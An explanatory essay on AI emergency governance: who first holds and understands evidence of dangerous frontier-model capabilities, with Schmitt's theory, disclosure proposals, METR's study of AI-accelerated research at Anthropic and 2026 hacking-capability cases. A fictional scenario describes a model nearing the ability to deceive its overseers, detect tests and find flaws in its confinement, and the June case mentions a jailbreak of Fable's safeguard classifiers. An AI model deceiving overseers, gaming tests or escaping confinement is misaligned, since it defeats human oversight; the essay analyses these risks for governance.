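# Who knows first whether an AI emergency exists: developers, governments and the evidence between them

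## What is an AI emergency, and who may declare one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of its time. A company trains one by running enormous quantities of text, computer code and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Lawmakers want a more precise definition and usually base it on the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would count anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations as a frontier developer, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

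Developers learn what a model can do and tends to do largely through structured tests called evaluations. An evaluation might test whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The capability evidence consists of these results, training records, usage logs and incident records. Some of it comes from internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that built it, often before or instead of public release. Leading developers also publish policies that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises extra safeguards or a halt. Some laws now require such policies.

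Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies without settling what counts as one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same watch list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. The paper uses "emergency" only for something close to a catastrophe, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) defines it more broadly, as a time-sensitive threat to national security, so the term can apply before anyone is hurt.

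The wider idea is more useful here because the difficult cases come before a disaster. Afterwards, people can see the harm without a company's test results, although they may need those results to learn that an AI system caused it. Four kinds of earlier case recur in the literature. A model may turn out to have a dangerous capability that nobody planned, such as real skill at helping people make biological weapons. A system may escape its operators' control, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. A foreign state or a criminal group may steal a model's weights, after which the developer's safeguards no longer restrict its use. Or AI may begin to speed up AI research, so that each model helps to build a stronger successor faster than people can check the work. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in 2026, reports early signs of this last process, known as recursive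 self-improvement, in current systems.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, includes other kinds of AI crisis, such as financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures and autonomous weapons that misidentify their targets. A finance ministry or an army would notice those as soon as anyone did. The question of who knows first therefore concerns only emergencies whose early signs appear in a developer's own records.

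### The sovereign and the exception

Carl Schmitt, a German constitutional lawyer, gave the most famous answer to who declares an emergency. His *Political Theology* of 1922 opens, in George Schwab's English translation, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the state suspends its ordinary law to meet it.

Schmitt argued that legal rules assume a normal situation and that no rule applies to chaos. The drafters of a constitution cannot foresee the details of an extreme emergency or list the measures that will end it, so the text alone cannot settle whether one has arrived. Somebody has to judge that, and a constitution can at most indicate who. That person decides both whether the emergency exists and what to do about it. Schmitt located sovereignty in this "monopoly to decide" rather than in the monopoly of force.

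Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and scholars still dispute how far his theory of the 1920s led to this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts. The same entry gives the liberal reply to his theory, which is that law contains rules of competence, assigning decisions to particular offices, as well as rules about conduct. A constitution can name the body that declares an emergency, state the conditions, limit the duration and let a different body end it. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution did some of this by letting the president declare the exception and parliament demand its end.

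Schmitt answered first that Article 48 divided only the power to enter an emergency, and that once one began, the president's power had no limit. He also held that legal recognition hardly matters, because the sovereign is whoever can in fact take the decision. The encyclopedia entry replies that in many western democracies nobody could suspend the whole of the law, yet these countries plainly have legal orders. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* adds that even a state under the most extreme emergency powers never falls entirely under one person's will, because institutions and informal pressures still constrain whoever holds those powers.

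The liberals have the better argument about how power should be held. But Schmitt is right on a narrower point that also applies to AI, which is that no list of triggers will be complete. Current proposals take the liberal side. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, would let government issue emergency orders to AI developers, subject to prompt court review. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to fix trigger conditions in advance and give their AI safety institutes a formal mandate for crises. A capability threshold is one such trigger, but it works only for dangers that somebody foresaw, and only if somebody runs the test and reports the score.

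Scholars disagree about whether law should govern emergencies at all. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides them into legalists, who write emergency powers into the constitution and constrain them, and extralegalists, who think a serious crisis calls for a response outside the law. Extralegalists draw partly on John Locke's seventeenth-century account of prerogative, the executive's power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. Locke's example was pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Both camps assume that the authorities can tell when an emergency exists, as they can with a fire.

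### Finding an emergency and wielding the power

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to respond to it, whereas Schmitt gave both to the sovereign. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats the Roman dictatorship as the classical model of constitutional emergency power. When the Senate judged that a danger was too great for the ordinary magistrates, it called on the consuls, the two annually elected heads of government, to name a dictator. He held sweeping powers for at most six months, and his task was to restore the existing constitution. Because he could not appoint himself or decide whether the emergency was real, he was not a sovereign by Schmitt's definition.

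Roman practice was messier than the model. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood", and van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, uses it to argue for reading Roman law in its political and religious setting instead of as pure doctrine. The design is still clear enough, and modern constitutions depart from it. Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 gives both the judgement and the powers to the president, who need only consult other office-holders first. In the United States, the president declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act and then uses the powers this makes available, while Congress can vote to end the emergency afterwards. Since the American president doesn't have to convince a separate body beforehand, much depends on what information reaches the president's office.

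The Roman design assumes that the Senate can find out about an emergency. In Livy's history of Rome, Cincinnatus is appointed dictator in 458 BC after five horsemen slip through enemy lines to report that a consul and his army are under siege. The besieged men badly wanted the Senate to know, since their lives depended on rescue. A frontier developer with an alarming test result may want help too, but it may also fear a delayed product, a rival's advantage or an order to switch the model off. Separating the body that decides whether an emergency exists from the person who uses the emergency powers protects a republic against rulers who invent emergencies, but it doesn't help if that body never hears of a real one.

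### Five steps from evidence to action

Between a dangerous fact and a response to it lie five steps, and different people may take each of them.

1. **Holding the evidence.** Someone possesses the test results and logs, or can look at them at will.
2. **Understanding it.** Someone knows what the test measured, how the company built the model and whether the result is a fluke.
3. **Making an emergency finding.** Someone judges that the known facts amount to an emergency.
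4. **Declaring.** Someone with legal standing announces the emergency in a form that changes what the law permits.
5. **Acting.** Someone halts a training run, withdraws a model, secures the weights or warns the people at risk.

Understanding the evidence should be treated separately from possessing it, because someone can have the evidence without knowing what it means. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that an AI incident may not involve a computer break-in. If a model coaches someone through making a biological weapon, every system may be working as its engineers intended, and a government's cyber-incident team would have nothing familiar to look for. The site includes frontier developers among those whose help a government would need to diagnose such an event.

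Finding that an emergency exists also takes judgment. A test score measures how often a model completed a task, but whether that amounts to an emergency depends on other facts about the world and on how much risk the judge will tolerate. Schmitt saw that it matters who judges. He wrote that public order looks different depending on whether a militaristic bureaucracy, a radical party or "a self-governing body controlled by the spirit of commercialism" decides when it is under threat.

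A scenario by Wasil and colleagues shows how a company can have evidence of an AI emergency without anyone declaring one. The fictional company's previous model made its AI research two or three times faster, and early estimates suggest that the new one makes it ten times faster. Evaluations suggest that the new model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, can tell when it is being tested, and can find flaws in the software that confines it. The company only partly understands this evidence, because a model that recognises a test can distort the result. Some employees have privately concluded that there is an emergency, but they don't know which official to contact. The company's leaders use the model for research anyway, because they fear that a less cautious competitor will overtake them. Officials in Washington have heard of runaway AI research but rank it below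 their other security concerns. The scenario is fictional, so it can't show that real companies behave this way, but nothing in it requires anyone to break the law or lie.

A politician can also find that an emergency exists without having the power to declare one. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency." His speech changed no law because only the president can make a formal declaration, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders's reasons included the possible loss of millions of jobs, and he needed no secret test results to make his finding. A declaration can also outlast the facts behind it. The national emergency that President Carter proclaimed over the hostages in Tehran in November 1979 was still in force in late 2025, after its forty-sixth renewal, according to the 2026 essay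 *The Captured Exception*. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI catastrophe may make officials' use of emergency powers routine before any actual emergency occurs. Because governments can declare emergencies on little or no evidence, the question of who knows first is about findings that have good grounds.

Ordering an emergency action and carrying it out can also fall to different people. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models and would let the federal government order its use in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. The company's engineers would still carry out the order.

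### The argument

With the steps apart, the argument that developers decide first takes this form. The word in italics marks the step that each premise concerns.

1. *Holding.* The capability evidence that would first show a frontier model to be dangerous arises mostly inside its developer, and governments see most of it only if the developer passes it on.
2. *Understanding.* The developer's staff can usually interpret that evidence sooner and better than officials can.
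3. *Finding.* Nobody can make a well-founded emergency finding without the evidence and some grasp of it. The developer can therefore make the finding before any government can.
4. *Declaring.* Governments do not, as a rule, declare an emergency that they have no good reason to believe in. What the developer discloses, and when, therefore settles whether and when a declaration comes.
5. *Acting.* Until then the developer alone chooses whether to release the model, restrict it, halt it or carry on, and nobody can reverse some of those choices.

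**Conclusion.** In practice, AI developers decide whether an AI emergency exists before any government can.

The premises about holding and understanding are claims of fact. Wilkinson and colleagues make much the same claim when they write that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, but this is a judgement, and they give no measurement to support it. The plan that Zhang and colleagues propose for China is perhaps stronger evidence. China has a strong emergency apparatus and requires security assessments before release, yet the plan still has developers run the dangerous-capability tests that would serve as its early warning.

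Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release illustrates the premise about acting. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that no government had the authority to require or prevent that decision.

The premise about declaring is the weakest of the five. A developer may keep a government from reaching a finding by staying silent, but it cannot make a government declare an emergency by giving a warning, because officials may disbelieve the warning, take it for marketing or prefer to do nothing. The conclusion is therefore too strong if "decide" means settling the matter for everyone, though it remains a serious claim if "decide" means controlling whether anyone else gets the chance to judge.

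### Knowing is not deciding

The first objection concerns the word "decide". A seismologist may be the first to know that an earthquake is coming, but that knowledge doesn't give her authority over the city. *The Captured Exception* supports this objection with an event from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a one-page letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch the models off worldwide. The essay concludes that the state commands the exception and is therefore sovereign over the laboratories, however much they know.

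Schmitt would have agreed. On his account, no body of facts settles whether an exception exists, so the sovereign need not be the best-informed party. A developer could not be a sovereign in his sense, because it cannot suspend a law or order a rival to stop, and it lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as the backing of a sufficiently large and powerful constituency. When he remarked that factual ability counts for more than legal title, he meant the ability to set the law aside, so the remark does not favour the companies.

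The objection that "knowing is not deciding" therefore defeats any claim that developers rule, but it is weaker against the claim about findings. A government with unlimited power to act still has to know when to use it, and without the evidence it will miss real emergencies or act against imaginary ones. The objection would defeat the whole argument only if the knowledge reached people with the power to decide, whatever the developer preferred. Either the government must have a way to get the evidence that the company cannot block, or the company must reliably hand it over. Officials must also be able to interpret the evidence while there is still time for action to help, which is hard if someone has already copied the weights. The only alternative is a government willing to act on suspicion and accept the consequences of false alarms.

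Governments can try to meet these conditions in several ways. One is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both do this. Another is a legal duty to report critical safety incidents, which different laws define differently. A developer may also admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing, staff-like access to the company, and a state may gather its own intelligence. Testers, regulators and assessors all face the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that a company has declared everything it has.

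## What do developers know that governments do not?

Four kinds of capability evidence matter most to the claim that developers know first, and outsiders see a little of each: training records, tests of models without their safeguards, logs of how staff use unreleased models, and measurements of how much AI speeds up the developer's own research.

A developer's earliest evidence comes from its training records. A frontier model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then practises tasks such as writing code, in reinforcement learning. Engineers track the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after its pretraining, but that labs rarely share such data. A developer may therefore know that an unusually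 capable model is coming before anybody has tested it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies also measure every few months how much their training methods have improved, and asks them to publish the figures.

Developers can also test a model without its safeguards. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and filters block others. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), company staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Tests on such a version measure what the model can do, whereas an outsider's tests on the public version measure what it can do with safeguards in place. The results differ most for dangerous skills, because those are what the safeguards are meant to suppress. Anthropic did publish detailed benchmark scores for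 Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing the model (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*), but the company chose what to publish and when.

Logs of internal use are the evidence outsiders see least. Charnock and colleagues cite public statements in which OpenAI said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and Anthropic said its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development. These statements confirm internal use, but outsiders can't learn from them how long the models worked unsupervised or how often they did something alarming.

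Research speed-up is harder to hide completely, because faster research should eventually produce better public models. But those models arrive late and could have improved for other reasons, and the direct measurements stay inside the company. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, noted in its review that Anthropic relied on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. The public saw only summaries of this evidence. A developer that has the evidence may still misread it. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

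### Internal deployment and the regulator's circle

Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it and the company already uses it for real work. The second condition separates deployment from development.

Much of what people learn about a model comes from its use outside the company. After a public release, users report odd behaviour, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own, whether or not the developer wants them to. None of this happens when a model is kept internal, so Kwon and Casper conclude that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose about it.

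The hidden models may also be the riskier ones. A public chatbot can't run code on its developer's servers, but an internal research model may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, often with fewer safeguards. Internal models may also change more often. Customers want stable products, so companies release public models in distinct versions, but engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools whenever they like. An assessment made in March may not describe the model that staff are using in April. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer decides which changes are material enough to require a new assessment.

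Kwon and Casper's most important point is that establishing jurisdiction is circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Suppose a company trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own research. Before demanding the test results, an official must have grounds to think that the law covers this model. That may depend on whether staff are using the model for operations or only studying it, and on how widely they use it. The official can't settle this without the very records they want to demand.

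The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in September 2025, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. But officials would already have to know which company to investigate, and enforcement would begin only once a company released a system externally. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before they begin testing.

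Officials need to know that something exists before they can ask about it, and this is a bigger problem with models than with companies. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and officials know their names, but they have no list of the models inside those companies. A legislature can remove the need to know what to ask for by making developers report on a fixed schedule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require regular summaries about internal use, although Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verifying them. Scheduled reporting therefore solves the problem of jurisdiction but leaves officials dependent on what the developer writes.

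### What developers could disclose

The contents of developers' reports matter if officials are to depend on them. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what reports on internal models should contain, and they propose a list.

They also use a wider definition of internal deployment than Kwon and Casper. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use the same model. A company that released a model and then set many copies of it to work on its successor would have no internal deployment under the narrower definition, but would under theirs.

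| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of automated AI research; sudden jumps in areas such as hacking; the share of the company's internal AI computing that goes to these models |
| Usage | The tasks that staff give the models; whether models run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
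| Safety mitigations | Monitoring in place; whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many people have access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

Several of these would have helped the officials in Wasil and colleagues' fictional case of runaway AI research. For instance, a shift of computing power towards internal models can indicate that a company is automating its research.

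Developers can reasonably object that details of their computing use could warn competitors of a new model long before its release, or frighten them into automating their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues respond that the public could get summaries while regulators and trusted outsiders get the details in confidence. To limit the burden of testing, developers could report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

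The paper concedes that nothing can remove the risk to the developer that a regulator will find its practices concerning. This risk matters most for the question of who knows first, because a developer with alarming results has the most reason to give vague answers. The list would still help, because precise questions leave less room for vagueness and the answers create a record against which others can later check the developer's conduct. But the developer would run most of the tests and write the answers.

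### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

Companies normally keep the pretraining loss of their models private. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published its own in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the measure to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

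The measure is simple. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". One shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it gave to "chocolate". One does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

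loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual next token)

N is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Converted from logarithms, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric average) of about 37 per cent, GPT-4 about 40 per cent and the third model about 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70. If that is right, its engineers will learn from internal loss figures that a model has reached this range before anyone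 outside the company has used it.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates how fast loss is falling from the figures OpenAI released for 13 models, all measured on the same test text. It plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines with a break between them, leaving an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. The break falls in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate.

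Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation without the release. The company took the test text from its own private code, and its customers use finished models, not the base models that come out of pretraining. But anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* could compare their loss on code, web text and other data without a company's private records.

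Public test scores did not reveal the change either. METR researchers wrote on 5 December that OpenAI's loss had departed from its earlier trend while two broad indexes of capability had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, they hypothesised that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. An official who followed the indexes would have missed the break. OpenAI had the loss figures as it trained each model, but it could not have recognised a new trend from a single result in February.

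### What the sevenfold figure leaves open

Loss is falling about seven times faster than before, but ability is not necessarily growing that much faster. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can make an enormous difference to its ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast (35 to 75 per cent) as the best open-weight models overall. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

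Slow earlier progress also explains much of the ratio's size. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although OpenAI's products improved greatly in that time. Almost any renewed progress in pretraining would look dramatic by comparison.

The reason progress returned is disputed. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it may flatten again. AI systems may instead now be improving the training methods, which would be much closer to an emergency. OpenAI knows how much computing power each model took, but the published chart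 leaves this out, so readers can't use it to distinguish between the two explanations. Raschka also regrets the omission.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect an average taken per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely. Different developers' figures are hard to compare for similar reasons, so the loss curve Anthropic published on 4 December does not directly show which company is ahead.

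The acceleration is probably real, given its size, but its cause is still unclear. In terms of the five steps from evidence to action, OpenAI gave outsiders one piece of evidence but kept most of the information they would need to understand it.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether AI is causing the acceleration matters more for an emergency finding than the pace of any single measure, because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can check it. The best evidence comes from a study that Anthropic allowed METR to conduct inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that between August and October 2026 a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its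 models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses these two numbers to estimate that AI alone is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. A simple calculation roughly reproduces this figure: if accelerations multiply, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74. The estimate is therefore inferred from METR's work and adds no new observation of the company. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all concluded from it that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

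METR's estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when one includes other companies' models. The 80 per cent figure is even harder to assess because, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the full report.

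Doubling overall progress would imply a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra notes that progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If both had contributed equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a threefold gain in methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises her estimate to around ten because ideas get harder to find as research advances.

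Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure, but METR had already found an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this makes a more than twofold researcher speed-up plausible, though he acknowledges that colleagues disagree. Writing code faster does little to speed up a project that is waiting for an experiment to finish.

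Even outside specialists who follow the subject full time did not expect this much acceleration. Less than three months before their update, the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' models put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 at below 4 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still believe that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. He was not surprised himself, because people inside the labs had been warning publicly that progress was fast. Any government could have read those warnings, but governments did not have access to the data behind them.

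In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disagrees about how visible Anthropic's acceleration was and what caused it. In nostalgebraist's view, anyone could see it in ordinary public scores from late 2025. It resembles OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when OpenAI began using reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may simply have had the same boost later. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but that does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The redacted evidence might settle the dispute.

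Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, disagreed with the company about a lower, early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders with good access can therefore dispute a developer's finding, but most governments lack comparable access.

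METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for a full copy. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day that the need to keep the material from competitors did not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee is not part of the government, and AISI, a government body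 that works with Anthropic, may have seen more of the evidence. White's letter mentions that partnership but does not claim that AISI has the redacted material.

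## Who decided first in the cases of 2026?

Three times in 2026, a developer or government restricted frontier models because of their skill at hacking. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In June, the US Commerce Department forced two later Anthropic models offline. In August, OpenAI paused part of its work on an unreleased model called Astra. No government declared a formal emergency in these cases. But each time, someone judged that a model posed an urgent threat to security, which meets the wider definition of an emergency that Wasil and colleagues use. The cases can therefore test the argument that developers decide first.

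The danger was much the same each time. Large programs contain flaws, and an attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't repaired. A model that finds zero-days and writes the exploits by itself would help anyone who wants to attack a bank or a power grid. Both companies still wanted some people to have it because it would also help them repair the flaws first.

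### April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced the model and said it would not release it generally. Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. The company would instead share Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners.

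It is less clear when governments learned of the model. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the American and British governments were briefed alongside the announcement. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on the later dispute, assumes that the American government knew well before then. Neither gives a date for the first briefing.

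An agency with access to a model can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's conclusions in a briefing. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos by 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using it, even though the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of its models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, had received a briefing but still had no access. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

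The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system. On 21 April his department was still negotiating for access to the model, so its response at that point relied on what others had told it.

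Anthropic's warning had reached Washington, but people close to the government did not agree on how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House AI tsar who still advised the president, suggested Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem, according to Hyperdimensional. A few weeks later he argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, thought the danger came from AI hacking in general, not from one company's model.

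Britain was better placed than most other countries because it had its own technical finding, though it needed access to the model to make one. AISI assessed Mythos and found it substantially more capable at hacking than any model it had tested before (The Next Web, 2026). Foreign governments and businesses elsewhere clamoured for access after the announcement, according to Herrera and Nolan. The European Union already had a law requiring developers to document their models' capabilities and reduce serious risks, but nobody could enforce those provisions until August, as Just Security points out.

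Organisations abroad also came to depend on Washington for access to Mythos. Some weeks after the announcement, Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, that it wanted to give access to, and the administration approved it. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could sharply change the threat from hackers within months. By then Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for more than three months.

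The April case fits the argument well, because Anthropic produced the evidence, understood it first, judged it and acted on it. The disclosure laws in California and New York give regulators no power to halt a release. But Anthropic did not fully control the consequences of its decision. Within weeks, according to Just Security, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. The American and British governments could also check a good deal themselves once they had the model, so from late April they no longer depended entirely on Anthropic's description of it.

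### June: the Commerce Department forces two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model of the same class. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable's protections included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such protections, usually by wording a request in an unusual way.

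The US government had a chance to examine Fable before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government, AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and that they did not object.

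Three days after the release, the government forced both models off the market. Axios, Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan between them supply the sequence.

| Date (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a jailbreak of Fable and report it to Anthropic. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encourage him to tell Bessent, and he does so that day. |
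| 11 to 12 June | At least five other companies also call senior officials. |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models unless the government grants a licence. |
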